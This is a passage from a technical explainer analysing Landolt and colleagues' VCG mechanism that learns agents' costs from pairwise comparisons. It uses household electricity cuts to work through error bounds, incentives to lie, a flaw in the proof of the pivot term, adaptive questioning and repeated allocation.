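The last step is rounding, since a design might assign a question 48.5 repetitions. Landolt and colleagues set aside $d(d+1)/2$ of the $K$ questions, divide the rest according to the design and round each number up. With 100 questions and two rooms, they would divide 97 and ask each of the two questions 49 times, 98 in total. The largest uncertainty is then at most $d / (K - d(d+1)/2)$.

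This bound does not depend on the number of possible allocations. Once the planner knows the $d$ weights, it can calculate the cost of every allocation, even if there are infinitely many. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, obtained the same independence when they used optimal design to decide which pairs of language-model outputs people should rate. This independence comes entirely from the assumption about features. If the allocations had unrelated costs, each would need its own weight, so $d$ would grow with the number of allocations.

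### How large is the error?

The error bound combines the design with a result about maximum likelihood. The planner starts by keeping every set of weights that makes the answers nearly as probable as the best-fitting weights do. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) works out how near is near enough for the true weights to be among them with probability $1-\delta$. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then enclose these weights in an ellipsoid, which is small in directions that the questions cover well. Its size depends on

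$$\gamma_K^2 = \kappa \left[ \log\frac{1}{\delta} + d \log\left( \max\left\{ e, \frac{4eBL(K-1)}{d} \right\} \right) \right],$$

where $L$ is a limit on the length of the feature vector and $\kappa$ measures how close to certain the answers can be.

Combining this with the design gives Lemma 1 of Landolt and colleagues. If an agent answers $K$ questions honestly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimated cost difference between any two allocations is wrong by at most

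$$\epsilon_K(\delta) = \gamma_K \sqrt{\frac{d}{K - d(d+1)/2}}.$$

For fixed $\kappa$, and up to logarithmic factors, this is of order $d\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/K}$. Halving the error takes about four times as many questions, as does keeping the error the same when the number of features doubles.

The formula's constants keep the error bound large even after many questions. For a two-room household whose costs differ by at most £5 between options, the formula gives an error of up to £2.60 after 1,000 questions, with $\delta$ at 5%. Reducing the bound to 5p would take nearly five million questions. The proof also appears to omit a factor of 2 inside the square root, and including it would raise the £2.60 to about £3.65.

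Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case. If the rooms cost £1.50 and £1, the typical error after 1,000 questions, calculated with the standard large-sample formula, is about 17p for both rooms together and 9p for the difference between them. The bound still has the right rate. Scheid and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no method of choosing and using comparisons can reduce the loss from picking the wrong option below order $d/\sqrt{K}$, which their own method achieves up to constants and logarithms.

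### Nearly certain answers

Much of the trouble with the constants comes from $\kappa$, the largest value that $1/\sigma'$ can take over all the questions and weights the planner considers possible. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Recommend*, give the formula

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(z)} = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}.$$

This equals 4 when the two options are equally good, about 150 at a utility difference of 5, and about 22,000 at a difference of 10.

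The slope $\sigma'$ matters because the planner observes how often an agent picks each option and must convert that frequency into pounds. Near a tie, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the frequency shifts the estimated cost difference by 0.4p. At a difference of £5, the same error shifts it by about 15p. In 100 answers, a household with a £5 difference has about an even chance of picking the cheaper option every time, and a household with a £6 difference has nearly a four in five chance. After 100 identical answers, the planner knows which option is cheaper but can hardly tell these two households apart.

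A small cost difference alone does not make a question informative. A cut of 1 kWh and no cut are close to a tie for household A, but they are so similar that the planner learns little about A's rate from the answer. The table shows roughly how many answers the planner would need to estimate that rate, which is 0.1, with a typical error of 0.01.

| Cut compared with no cut | Extra cost to A | Chance that A chooses no cut | Answers needed |
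|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kWh | £0.10 | 52.5% | 40,000 |
| 3 kWh | £0.90 | 71% | 600 |
| 5 kWh | £2.50 | 92% | 230 |
| 7 kWh | £4.90 | 99.3% | 570 |
| 10 kWh | £10.00 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The best question is one that A answers the same way about nine times in ten. D-optimal design would not produce this question, because with a single feature it maximises the determinant by always using the largest available feature difference. If A could cut up to 10 kWh, the planner would only ever ask A to compare 10 kWh with nothing, and would need nearly 100 times as many answers as with the 5 kWh question.

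This is because the matrix $V(\pi)$ leaves out the slope $\sigma'$. Nyarko (2019), in *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions*, notes that a design of this kind measures information correctly for the Bradley–Terry model only if people are indifferent between all the options. Lemma 1 remains valid, since $\kappa$ allows for the worst possible slope, but the questions may be far from optimal.

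Using the slope to design the comparisons is circular, because the slope depends on the weights the planner is trying to learn. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* describes how the best set of comparisons changes with the true weights. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026) describes the common approach of assuming a probability distribution for the weights and choosing questions that work well on average over it. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) instead proposes a criterion that does not depend on the unknown weights, and suggests asking questions in several rounds.

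A grid operator could more simply leave the largest cuts out of the questionnaire. Its estimates of what those cuts cost would then depend more on having the right features.

### Can better methods avoid the factor κ?

The error grows with $\kappa$ in a 2023 bound by Zhu and colleagues, but only with $\sqrt{\kappa}$ in a more recent bound by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. Even so, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $\kappa$, which grows exponentially with the largest cost difference the planner considers possible. If the operator knew only that A's rate did not exceed 0.5, it would have to allow for a difference of £50 between cutting 10 kWh and cutting nothing. Then $\kappa$ would be about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be of any use.

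Some of this dependence is unavoidable. Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues study a learner who tries out options, sees a success or failure each time and finally recommends one. They construct cases in which every available option has a nearly certain outcome, and prove that no method can do better than a limit set by the slope at the best option. Their algorithm matches that limit up to logarithmic factors. In terms of utility, the unavoidable error in these cases grows with the square root of $1/\sigma'$, as in the bound by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues. But the experiments show that adding a few poor but informative options can make learning much faster. A planner that can choose its own comparisons will often have such options.

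Other methods avoid the exponential growth by learning less. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the training of language models on human comparisons. Its algorithm repeatedly replaces the model that supplies the second answer in each pair with a better one, so that the two answers stay close in quality. The number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the range of possible scores, because it only has to find good answers and doesn't have to estimate exactly how bad the bad ones are.

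Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to predict which option in each pair people prefer. Once the planner is sure that the difference between two options is positive, more questions about its size don't improve this prediction, so their method concentrates on pairs that are still in doubt. D-optimal design selects pairs only by how uncertain each difference is, even if its sign is already clear.

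To set VCG payments, a planner must estimate the size of cost differences as well as their sign, even if it has already found a good allocation. To pay household A in the three-household example, it must estimate what B and C would lose if they did A's share as well. B would go from cutting 5 kWh to cutting 10 kWh, which would cost it another £15. If the planner asked B to choose between those two cuts, B would pick the larger one only about three times in ten million, so its answers would reveal little about the size of the difference. The planner has to work out the £15 from B's answers about smaller differences, and assume that B's discomfort grows with the square of the cut.

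## How much can an agent gain by lying when costs are only estimated?

A planner that has learned each household's costs from comparisons can use its estimates in the VCG formulas in place of bids. A household's answers then serve as a less precise bid. Even if the household answers honestly, the planner's estimate will usually be a little off, and the planner may assign it slightly too much or too little work. Different answers might have corrected that mistake, so a household can now sometimes gain by lying.

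### One questionnaire, one decision

Landolt and colleagues begin with a planner that decides only once, for instance when it buys a single piece of work from a crowd. Their mechanism has five steps:

1. The planner uses D-optimal design to choose $K$ comparisons for each agent, before anyone has answered anything.
2. Each agent says which option it prefers in each comparison.
3. The planner fits weights to each agent's answers separately, which gives it an estimated cost function $\hat{c}_i$ for every agent.
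4. It picks the feasible allocation $\hat{a}$ with the lowest total estimated cost.
5. It pays each agent a VCG payment calculated from the other agents' estimated costs.

Write $\hat{J}_{-i}(a)$ for the estimated cost of allocation $a$ to everyone except agent $i$, and $\hat{H}_i$ for the pivot term, which also comes from the others' estimates. Agent $i$ bears its true cost, so its utility is

$$u_i(\hat{a}) = \hat{H}_i - \hat{J}_{-i}(\hat{a}) - c_i(\hat{a}).$$

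The planner writes every questionnaire in advance, so agent $i$'s answers don't affect the other agents' questions. They also don't affect the other agents' answers, unless the agents talk to each other. Agent $i$'s answers matter to agent $i$ only because they help determine the allocation.

Theorem 1 of Landolt and colleagues covers each of the planner's three aims. The bounds use $\epsilon_K(\delta)$, the limit on the error in cost differences estimated from $K$ honest answers. If $K$ exceeds $d(d+1)/2$, each of the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

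- An agent gains at most $\epsilon_K(\delta)$ by answering dishonestly, whatever the others answer.
- An honest agent's utility is at least $-\epsilon_K(\delta)$.
- If everyone is honest, the social cost is at most $N\epsilon_K(\delta/N)$ above the lowest possible.

The last bound contains $N$ because the errors for different agents can add up. It contains $\delta/N$ because the planner needs all $N$ estimates to be good at once. After 1,000 questions, the error bound for the earlier two-room household was £2.60. The efficiency bound is about £7.90 for three such households and about £280 for a hundred.

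The other two bounds don't grow with $N$, because they depend only on the planner's error about the agent in question. Even if the estimates for everyone else are badly wrong or based on lies, the agent can gain at most $\epsilon_K(\delta)$. But the failure probability $\delta$ applies to each agent separately, so with a hundred honest households and $\delta$ at 5%, up to five of them, on average, could have estimates outside the bound.

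### Where the learning error enters the proof

Let $\hat{a}$ be the allocation if agent $i$ answers honestly, and $a'$ the allocation if it gives some other answers while everyone else's stay the same. The pivot term is the same in both cases, so it cancels when we subtract one utility from the other:

$$u_i(a') - u_i(\hat{a}) = \big[\hat{J}_{-i}(\hat{a}) + c_i(\hat{a})\big] - \big[\hat{J}_{-i}(a') + c_i(a')\big].$$

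If the planner knew $c_i$ exactly, $\hat{a}$ would minimise the expression in brackets and the right-hand side could not be positive. That was the ordinary VCG proof. Here the planner minimises a slightly different sum, with $\hat{c}_i$, the estimate from honest answers, in place of $c_i$. Adding and subtracting this estimate for both allocations gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_i(a') - u_i(\hat{a}) = {} & \big[\hat{J}_{-i}(\hat{a}) + \hat{c}_i(\hat{a})\big] - \big[\hat{J}_{-i}(a') + \hat{c}_i(a')\big] \\
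& + \big[c_i(\hat{a}) - c_i(a')\big] - \big[\hat{c}_i(\hat{a}) - \hat{c}_i(a')\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line cannot be positive, because $\hat{a}$ is the allocation that minimises $\hat{J}_{-i} + \hat{c}_i$. The second line is the true cost difference between two allocations minus the estimated one. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is no larger than $\epsilon_K(\delta)$, and therefore

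$$u_i(a') - u_i(\hat{a}) \le \epsilon_K(\delta).$$

The proof doesn't use the estimate formed from the dishonest answers. Agent $i$ can answer at random, follow a script or change its strategy halfway through, but all this can do is make the planner choose some other allocation $a'$.

By the first equation, agent $i$'s gain from a lie is exactly the resulting reduction in the sum of its own true cost and the others' estimated costs. If the planner has estimated the others' costs correctly, that sum is the true social cost, so a lie can benefit agent $i$ only if it leads the planner to an allocation with a lower true social cost than honest answers would have.

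The efficiency proof is similar. The planner chose $\hat{a}$ over the truly best allocation $a^*$, so the estimated total cost of $\hat{a}$ is no higher than that of $a^*$. Its true total cost can therefore exceed that of $a^*$ by at most the planner's error in estimating the difference between each agent's costs under the two allocations, summed over all agents.

### The three households again

Landolt and colleagues give no worked example of this kind, so the figures that follow come from applying their mechanism to the three households.

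Suppose household A's honest answers lead the planner to estimate its rate at 0.125 instead of the true 0.1, while the estimates for B and C are correct. An error of that size would be typical after about 37 answers to the question that compares a 5 kWh cut with no cut. With this estimate, the planner has A cut 8.89 kWh instead of 10. The social cost is £20.25 instead of £20, and A's utility is £19.75. If the planner had known A's true rate, A's utility would have been £20, the most that any answers could have earned it, so A could gain at most 25p by lying.

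The second line of the long equation above gives a limit of 52p in this case. That is how much the planner overestimates the extra cost to A of cutting 10 kWh instead of 8.89. The limit is about twice the real gain because the proof discards the first line. That line is negative, since the planner estimates that moving A to 10 kWh would raise the total cost by 28p.

The $\epsilon_K$ in the theorem must be far larger because it has to cover every pair of allocations. If A might have to cut anywhere from 0 to 20 kWh, the same error in its rate makes the estimated cost difference between those extremes wrong by £10.

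If the error is half as large, so that the planner puts A's rate at 0.1125, the most A could gain falls to about 7p. Social cost is nearly flat around the best allocation, so a mistake half as large adds only about a quarter as much cost. The theorem's $\epsilon_K$ only halves. With smooth costs and divisible work, the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K$, while the theorem's bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$.

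The theorem is still not needlessly weak, because some jobs can't be divided. In the plumber example, the true costs were £100, £130 and £150. If the cheapest plumber's honest answers led the customer to estimate £131, the customer would hire the second plumber. The cheapest would miss a £30 profit that a well-judged lie could have secured, and that gain is nearly as large as the £31 error. If the estimate had been £129, the cheapest plumber would have been hired anyway and a lie would have gained nothing.

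### Can a household find the profitable lie?

Household A would have trouble collecting its 25p, because it would have to make itself look cheaper when the planner was about to overestimate its rate and more expensive when the planner was about to underestimate it. It doesn't normally know which error the planner is about to make.

An agent can gain a little by exaggerating blindly. Suppose A's honest answers are equally likely to produce an estimate of 0.125 or 0.075. The underestimate hurts A more than the overestimate, because A then has to do too much work at a rising cost. A's utility averages £19.67. If A answers as though its rate were about 0.009 higher, the average rises by 4p. No fixed exaggeration gains more here, and a much larger one would lose money.

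A household that knew both its own rate and the planner's formula could do better by controlling how many times it gave each answer. If the planner asked it 100 times whether it would rather cut 3 kWh or 1 kWh, it could pick the smaller cut exactly 69 times, and the planner would arrive at 0.1. These answers are dishonest under Landolt and colleagues' definition because they are not independent random draws from the Bradley–Terry model, but they would give the planner a better estimate than honest answers usually do. A planner seems to have little reason to prevent this, and a household that could manage it could probably have filled in an ordinary bid.

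### Does an honest agent still break even?

The guarantee for honest agents' utility has a problem unrelated to learning. Landolt and colleagues' preprint takes the pivot term over the whole feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, the rule that left household A £20 worse off in the earlier example. That example assumes perfect estimates, for which the theorem promises a utility of at least zero, so asking more questions would not fix the problem.

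The proof goes wrong at the inequality

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \big[\hat{J}_{-i}(a) + \hat{c}_i(a)\big] \le \min_{a \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{J}_{-i}(a).$$

The inequality generally holds in the opposite direction, because adding a cost that is never negative cannot lower a minimum. In the example, the left-hand side is £20 and the right-hand side is zero. The justification offered is that the planner can ignore agent $i$ if including it doesn't reduce the total cost, but the right-hand side leaves out only agent $i$'s cost, and the planner can still use the agent's labour.

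The repair is to take the minimum on the right over $\mathcal{F}_{-i}$, the allocations in which agent $i$ supplies nothing. The earlier proof for exact bids then carries over to estimated costs. If $a^{-i}$ is the cheapest of these allocations for the others by the planner's estimates, it gives

$$u_i(\hat{a}) \ge \big[\hat{c}_i(\hat{a}) - \hat{c}_i(a^{-i})\big] - \big[c_i(\hat{a}) - c_i(a^{-i})\big] \ge -\epsilon_K(\delta).$$

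So the theorem's bound holds for the corrected payment rule. The truthfulness result doesn't need correcting because the pivot term cancels out, and the efficiency result doesn't involve payments. In the abstract published with the AISTATS proceedings in May 2026, Landolt and colleagues still list individual rationality among the properties they prove. Anyone who implements the mechanism should use the restricted minimum.

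Even with the right pivot term, an honest agent can lose money if the planner underestimates its cost. Suppose the second plumber's honest answers led the customer to estimate his cost at £95 instead of £130, with the other two estimates correct. That plumber would get the job, receive £100 and lose £30. Households are less likely to lose money when the work is divisible. B, whose true rate is 0.2, would lose money only if the planner estimated its rate at less than 0.067, a third of the true figure.

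A planner could rule out most such losses by adding $\epsilon_K(\delta)$ to every payment as a flat bonus. The bonus would not depend on anyone's answers, so it would not affect their honesty. But at £2.60 per household, it could easily cost more than the cuts.

### The simulation

Landolt and colleagues also tested VCG payments in their earlier simulation, in which one household answers as if its cost parameters were higher or lower than they are. The households had to cut a total of 15 kWh, with 15 possible allocations for each household. Even 15 allocations give $15^2 = 225$ ordered comparisons per household. The table shows the largest gain over honest answers in 20 runs, in dollars, after 1,000 questions.

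| Shift in the household's parameters | Largest gain under pay-as-bid | Largest gain under VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

These are the best results out of 20, so they overstate the typical gain from lying. The standard deviation across runs under VCG was 0.02 or 0.03, and the largest of 20 results is usually almost two standard deviations above the average. The average gain from lying was therefore probably close to zero or negative for all four shifts. By the same rough reasoning, overstating costs under pay-as-bid gained the household about 10 cents on average. When the planner had asked only a few questions, lying was sometimes profitable under VCG too.

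Four fixed shifts are a narrow test of a theorem about every possible strategy, and none of them resembles the counting trick. A more demanding test, which would have been easy to run, is to compare the household's utility when the planner has its true parameters with what its honest answers earned. No lie can earn the household more than it gets when the planner has those parameters, so the difference would be the exact limit on the gain from lying in each run.

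The simulation also could not have revealed the problem with the pivot term, because both utilities compared in the table include that term. Landolt and colleagues do not report checking whether honest households made a profit.

A separate simulation measured efficiency when everyone was honest, with up to 1,910 questions per household. The worst social cost in 50 runs approached the optimum at a rate consistent with the theorem's $1/\sqrt{K}$. We would expect $1/K$ if cuts were freely divisible, as in the three-household example, but a grid of 15 allocations is too coarse for that calculation to apply.

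### What changes if the questions adapt

Some questions in a fixed questionnaire are wasted. If A's costs turn out to be very low, the planner hardly needs to know what B thinks of the largest cuts, except to set A's payment. A planner that chose each question based on earlier answers could stop once it knew enough.

*Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation in the Generalized Vickrey Auction* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) presents a procedure of this kind for auctions in which buyers want bundles of goods. With 20 goods there are over a million bundles, too many for anyone to price. The auctioneer therefore keeps a provisional model of each buyer's values and uses two kinds of query. In a value query, the buyer states what a particular bundle is worth to them. In a demand query, the auctioneer quotes prices and proposes a bundle, and the buyer either accepts it as the best at those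 prices or names a better one.

The auctioneer uses its current models to compute the best allocation and prices at which every buyer should be content with it. It then presents both to the buyers as demand queries. If they all accept, the allocation is optimal and the auctioneer can stop, even if its models are wrong about bundles that never came up. If a buyer names a better bundle, that buyer's model must be wrong about either that bundle or the proposed one. The auctioneer uses two value queries to find out which, corrects the model and tries again.

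VCG payments require more information because each one depends on what would happen without a particular agent. The simplest way to get this information is to rerun the procedure with each agent left out in turn. *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction* (Parkes and Ungar, 2002) avoids the reruns by continuing to adjust the prices until they would also clear the market with any one agent missing. Lahaie and Parkes later built this method into their questions and proved that any procedure that finds the VCG payments must also find such prices.

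The three households illustrate why. B and C each cut 5 kWh if A takes part and 10 kWh if it doesn't. Prices that work in both situations must leave each of them equally happy with either cut, so the planner must offer each £15 more for the larger one. These two £15 differences add up to A's VCG payment of £30. An adaptive planner can skip questions about cuts that nobody would make in either situation, but it must still learn the £15 differences.

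Lahaie and Parkes assume exact answers, so there is no learning error and no $\epsilon$. This is a strong assumption for households, which struggle to state the number that a value query asks for. A single careless "yes" to a demand query could also end the process at the wrong allocation. Random mistakes do less harm to the planner that Landolt and colleagues describe, because it allows for them and averages over many answers.

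Lahaie and Parkes also obtain a different kind of guarantee, that honesty is an ex post Nash equilibrium. *A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie, 2007) defines this as a set of strategies in which each agent's choice is best given that the others follow theirs, whatever everyone's true values turn out to be. An honest agent would not regret its honesty even after learning everyone's values, provided the others are honest too, a condition that a dominant strategy does not require.

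Suppose the planner questions A first, and asks B about large cuts only if A seems expensive. Suppose also that B answers honestly about small cuts, but once the planner asks about large ones, it behaves as though its rate were 0.4 instead of 0.2. If A is honest, B is too, and A's utility is £20. If A claims a rate of 0.2, the planner asks B about large cuts, B exaggerates, and A ends up with £27.73, so honesty is no longer A's best choice. If B were honest whatever the planner asked, the same lie would cost A £2.22.

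B gains nothing from this habit, so it may be a minor concern. With a fixed questionnaire, the planner can ignore it, because B's questions are the same whatever A says.

The problem arises when A's answers influence B's questions. A planner can avoid this and still adapt by choosing each household's next question using only that household's earlier answers. The truthfulness proof would still work, provided the planner had an error bound for honest answers to questions chosen this way. Adapting would also help the planner choose the most informative comparisons, which depend on the costs it is trying to learn.

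However, the planner would give up some of the savings. Lahaie argues that a good procedure should use what it knows about one agent's preferences to guide its questions to another, which this restriction forbids. In simulated auctions of 20 goods, a procedure that shared information between buyers reached 99% efficiency on average, and the number of questions grew only in proportion to the number of bids needed to describe the buyers' preferences.

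## What changes when the planner learns while it allocates?

A grid operator needs households to cut their electricity use on many cold evenings, so it can learn about their costs as it goes instead of deciding everything from one questionnaire. But an agent that expects to deal with the planner again may accept a loss now if that earns it more later.

A paper mill in Maine did something like this in 2007. It had joined a New England programme that paid large users to draw less electricity from the grid. The programme set the mill's baseline by measuring its use over five working days. During those days the mill ran its own generator 3 megawatts lower than usual and bought the missing power from the grid for about $10,000. It then returned the generator to normal and received $379,016 over the following six months for staying below the baseline, according to the *Order Approving Stipulation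 and Consent Agreement* (2016) issued by FERC, the American energy regulator. FERC concluded that the cuts had never happened. The mill's owner agreed to the facts in a settlement but neither admitted nor denied fraud.

The same temptation exists in auctions. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes bidders who overbid at a loss, or pass up an item, to lower the minimum price the seller will set in future. In *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders*, Huang, Liu and Wang (2018) give the example of a seller who offers one item a day at whatever price would have earned the most from past bids. Bidding honestly is the best choice on any single day, but buyers who expect to return will bid no more than they must, and the price may sink almost to zero.

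### Stages of questions and cuts

Landolt and colleagues divide the planner's $T$ rounds into stages. Stage $s$ has four steps:

1. The planner uses D-optimal design to choose $K$ comparisons for each agent and asks them over $K$ exploration rounds.
2. It pays each agent $2BL$ per comparison, whatever the agent answers. $BL$ is the highest cost that any allocation could impose on an agent, given the limits $B$ on its weights and $L$ on its features, so the payment would cover living through both options.
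3. It estimates every agent's costs again.
4. For the next $\lfloor \tfrac{5}{6} K\sqrt{s} \rfloor$ exploitation rounds, it uses the VCG allocation and payments based on those estimates.

With $K = 5$, every stage has five exploration rounds, and the number of exploitation rounds rises from four in the first stage to 35 in the 71st. The proof assumes that the planner has $Ks$ answers from each agent by stage $s$, so the planner must pool the answers from all stages so far. The planner doesn't need to know when the programme will end, because the length of a stage doesn't depend on $T$.

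The schedule comes from *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), in which agents report a number after experiencing an allocation.

### Why the planner keeps the two phases apart

During exploration, a household's answers don't change its pay or its later questions, so in those rounds it is indifferent between answering honestly, lying and answering at random. The payment is also the same for both options in a pair, so it doesn't affect which one the household prefers.

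Households have a reason to be honest because their answers help determine the allocation in the exploitation rounds that follow. In each of those rounds, a household that lied can gain at most the current learning error, as in the one-shot case. The planner learns nothing from exploitation rounds, so a household cannot mislead it by how it behaves in them.

This creates a weakness near the end of a household's participation, because a household that plans to move next week will collect the same $2BL$ per question however little thought it gives to its answers.

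The New England programme also had separate phases, and they did not stop the paper mill. The programme measured first and paid afterwards, but days on which it accepted the mill's offer did not count towards the baseline, so the false measurement lasted for months. The mill profited because its own measurement directly set its payment, whereas under VCG a household's answers affect its payment only through the allocation.

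Kandasamy and colleagues also analyse a version that learns from every round, including exploitation rounds. It performed better in their simulation because it had more data, but its guarantee of honesty is weaker. The bound on the gain from lying grows with the number of agents, and it holds only if each of the others reports on a given allocation in the same way throughout. The guarantee is weaker because one agent's lies change what the others experience. If household A overstated its costs, B and C would have to make larger cuts. The planner would then learn more about what large cuts cost them, which would change its estimate of A's pivot term.

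### Why the losses grow as $T^{2/3}$

Let $\hat{a}_t$ be the allocation in round $t$ and $a^*$ the best one. Welfare regret is the extra social cost over all rounds:

$$R^w(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(J(\hat{a}_t) - J(a^*)\big).$$

Theorem 2 of Landolt and colleagues states that if $K$ exceeds $d(d+1)/2$, each of the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to constants and logarithmic factors in $T$:

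- An agent's total gain from dishonest answers is at most $d\,T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$.
- An honest agent's total utility is at least minus the same amount.
- If everyone is honest, welfare regret is at most $N d\,T^{2/3}\sqrt{\log(N/\delta)}$.

If the programme runs eight times as long, these totals become about four times as large, so the average per round halves. The averages approach zero in the long run, though the totals may keep growing. The second bound holds only with the corrected pivot term, as in the one-shot case.

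The power of two thirds comes from a compromise. Suppose the planner spends $E$ rounds exploring, and each costs society up to $C$ more than the best allocation would. The learning error is then about $c/\sqrt{E}$ for some constant $c$, and the planner pays for it in nearly all of the $T$ rounds. The total loss is about

$$CE + \frac{cT}{\sqrt{E}}.$$

If the planner explores for $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, the second term grows as $T^{3/4}$, and if it explores for $T^{3/4}$ rounds, the first term grows at that same rate. The sum is smallest at $E = (cT/2C)^{2/3}$, where both terms grow as $T^{2/3}$.

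The schedule keeps this balance automatically. After $s$ stages the planner has spent $Ks$ rounds exploring and about $\tfrac{5}{9}Ks^{3/2}$ exploiting. The total number of rounds $T$ therefore grows as $s^{3/2}$, so the number of exploration rounds grows as $T^{2/3}$.

### The simulation

Landolt and colleagues simulated 2,000 rounds with $K = 5$, which the theorem allows only if each household has at most two features. Counting through the schedule gives 355 exploration rounds, or 18% of the total. The proof allows up to $3K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is about 814. At one round an evening, the programme would last about five and a half years.

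Over 20 runs, average welfare regret fell at roughly the predicted rate of $T^{-1/3}$. This is weaker support for the theorem than it looks, because the share of rounds spent exploring falls at that rate by design. If most of the regret came from exploration, the curve would have had the same shape even if the estimates had improved much faster than the theorem requires. The published results don't separate regret in exploration rounds from regret in the other rounds. Every household in the simulation was honest, so the simulation didn't test whether anyone could profit by misleading the planner early on.

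### What exploration costs the planner

Welfare regret measures the agents' costs and ignores what the planner pays them. Exploration payments alone can reach

$$2BL \times 3K^{1/3}T^{2/3} = 6BL\,K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

per agent. In the three-household example, suppose the operator knows that nobody's rate exceeds 0.2, which is the true rate of B and C, and that a household might have to cut anything up to 20 kWh. Then $BL$ is £80, and each household receives £160 per comparison. Over 355 comparisons that comes to £56,800 each, or £170,400 for all three. The VCG payments in the other 1,645 rounds would total about £88,000 if the estimates were perfect. The operator would be paying roughly twice as much for the questions as for the cuts.

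Kandasamy and colleagues bound the planner's losses in an easier problem, where agents receive things of value, such as computing services. The planner can let these agents try each option for free, but it would have to compensate people for going without heating.

The planner could reduce the bill by varying the payment with the question, provided the payment doesn't depend on the answer. If A compares a 5 kWh cut with no cut, the two options together can't cost it more than £5 at a rate of 0.2, so a £5 payment would be enough. Even a comparison between a 20 kWh cut and no cut needs only £80.

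The theorem also omits the cost of buying power when exploration doesn't deliver the cut that the grid requires. The planner chooses exploration questions to learn about each household, so the options need not add up to that cut. With one feature per household, D-optimal design always compares the largest cut with none. If all three households actually tried these options on the same evenings, the operator would get 60 kWh on one evening and nothing on another, when it needs 20 kWh on both. On the evening with no cuts, it would have to buy power elsewhere, but welfare regret would rate that evening above the best allocation that meets the requirement.

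### Neighbours who react

The proof measures what an agent gains by lying by changing that agent's answers and holding everyone else's fixed. This is reasonable for a single questionnaire, because nobody has seen an allocation before answering. But by stage 2, B knows what it had to cut in stage 1 and what it received, and both depended on A's answers.

This doesn't matter if B is always honest. But suppose A answers as if its rate were 0.2 in the first stage, and B sees its own cut rise from 5 to 6.67 kWh and claims a rate of 0.4 from then on. A's lie costs it £2.22 in each of the first four exploitation rounds, or £8.88 in total. A then answers honestly. Once the old answers carry little weight, B's exaggeration leaves A with £30.48 a round instead of £20. A's total gain, at £10.48 a round, grows in proportion to $T$, so it eventually exceeds any bound that grows as $T^{2/3}$.

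B would lose £1.22 a round by exaggerating alone, so it needs some other reason to exaggerate. One possible reason is that A keeps exaggerating too. If A claims 0.2 and B claims 0.4, A earns £27.73 and B earns £11.20, compared with £20 and £6.67 when both are honest. In a single decision, each would earn even more by reporting honestly while the other exaggerated. When the decision repeats, each has a reason to keep exaggerating, because the other might stop if it did. They could reach this arrangement without speaking to each other.

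Huang and colleagues warn against assuming that later bids will stay the same whatever an agent bids today. They limit what agents can observe. Each bidder sees only its own result, and the auction uses techniques from data privacy to ensure that one bid has little influence on anyone else's result in the same round. They also need bidders either to take part in only a small share of the rounds or to care less about the future than the present. A large programme would get some of this protection from its size, since one household among thousands hardly changes its neighbours' cuts, but in a programme with three households, B would almost certainly notice what A has done.

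The proof by Kandasamy and colleagues appears to have the same gap. In both cases, the guarantee still holds for an agent whose neighbours are honest, or at least don't react to past allocations. This is close to the usual standard for repeated decisions. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) requires honesty to be an agent's best choice after any history, provided that the others report honestly.

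### Costs that change

The theorem also assumes that each agent's costs stay the same for all $T$ rounds. Over five and a half years a household may have a baby, insulate the loft or get used to the cold. If A's costs doubled after 40 stages, the planner would need another 40 stages before half of its answers described the new costs. It could discard old answers, but then the number of useful ones would stop growing and accuracy would stop improving. Landolt and colleagues leave changing costs as an open problem.

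Bergemann and Välimäki show how VCG payments can work when private values change. Agents report their current situation in every period, and each payment reflects an agent's effect on the others, now and later. Suppose two people need the same machine for jobs worth £100 and £80. Waiting one period reduces a job's value by 10%. The person with the £100 job goes first and pays £8, the amount the other person loses by waiting. In a one-off auction, where the loser never gets the machine, the price would be £80.

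The same may apply to household cuts. If one cold evening makes the next harder to bear, then A's cut tonight also spares B some discomfort tomorrow, and A's payment should include that benefit. The payments in the multi-round algorithm count only the current round. However, Bergemann and Välimäki assume that agents can state their values and that the planner knows how likely each change is, and neither assumption holds for a planner that has to rely on comparisons.

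### Why not ask everything at the start?

Landolt and colleagues suggest that the questions could take the form of questionnaires or tests. If the planner uses only questionnaires, nobody has to sit in the cold to answer, so there is little reason to spread the questions over five years. The planner could ask all 355 before the first cut.

It would then start with estimates that the staged version reaches only in its last stage. With 355 answers about cutting 5 kWh or nothing, the typical error in the estimate of A's rate would be about 0.008, which would add about 3p to the social cost each evening. After the first stage's five answers, that estimate would be little better than a guess. Households would have no earlier allocations to react to, and the planner would need to pay them only for their time. The compromise behind the $T^{2/3}$ rate would also disappear, because that rate depends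 on exploration being costly in every round.

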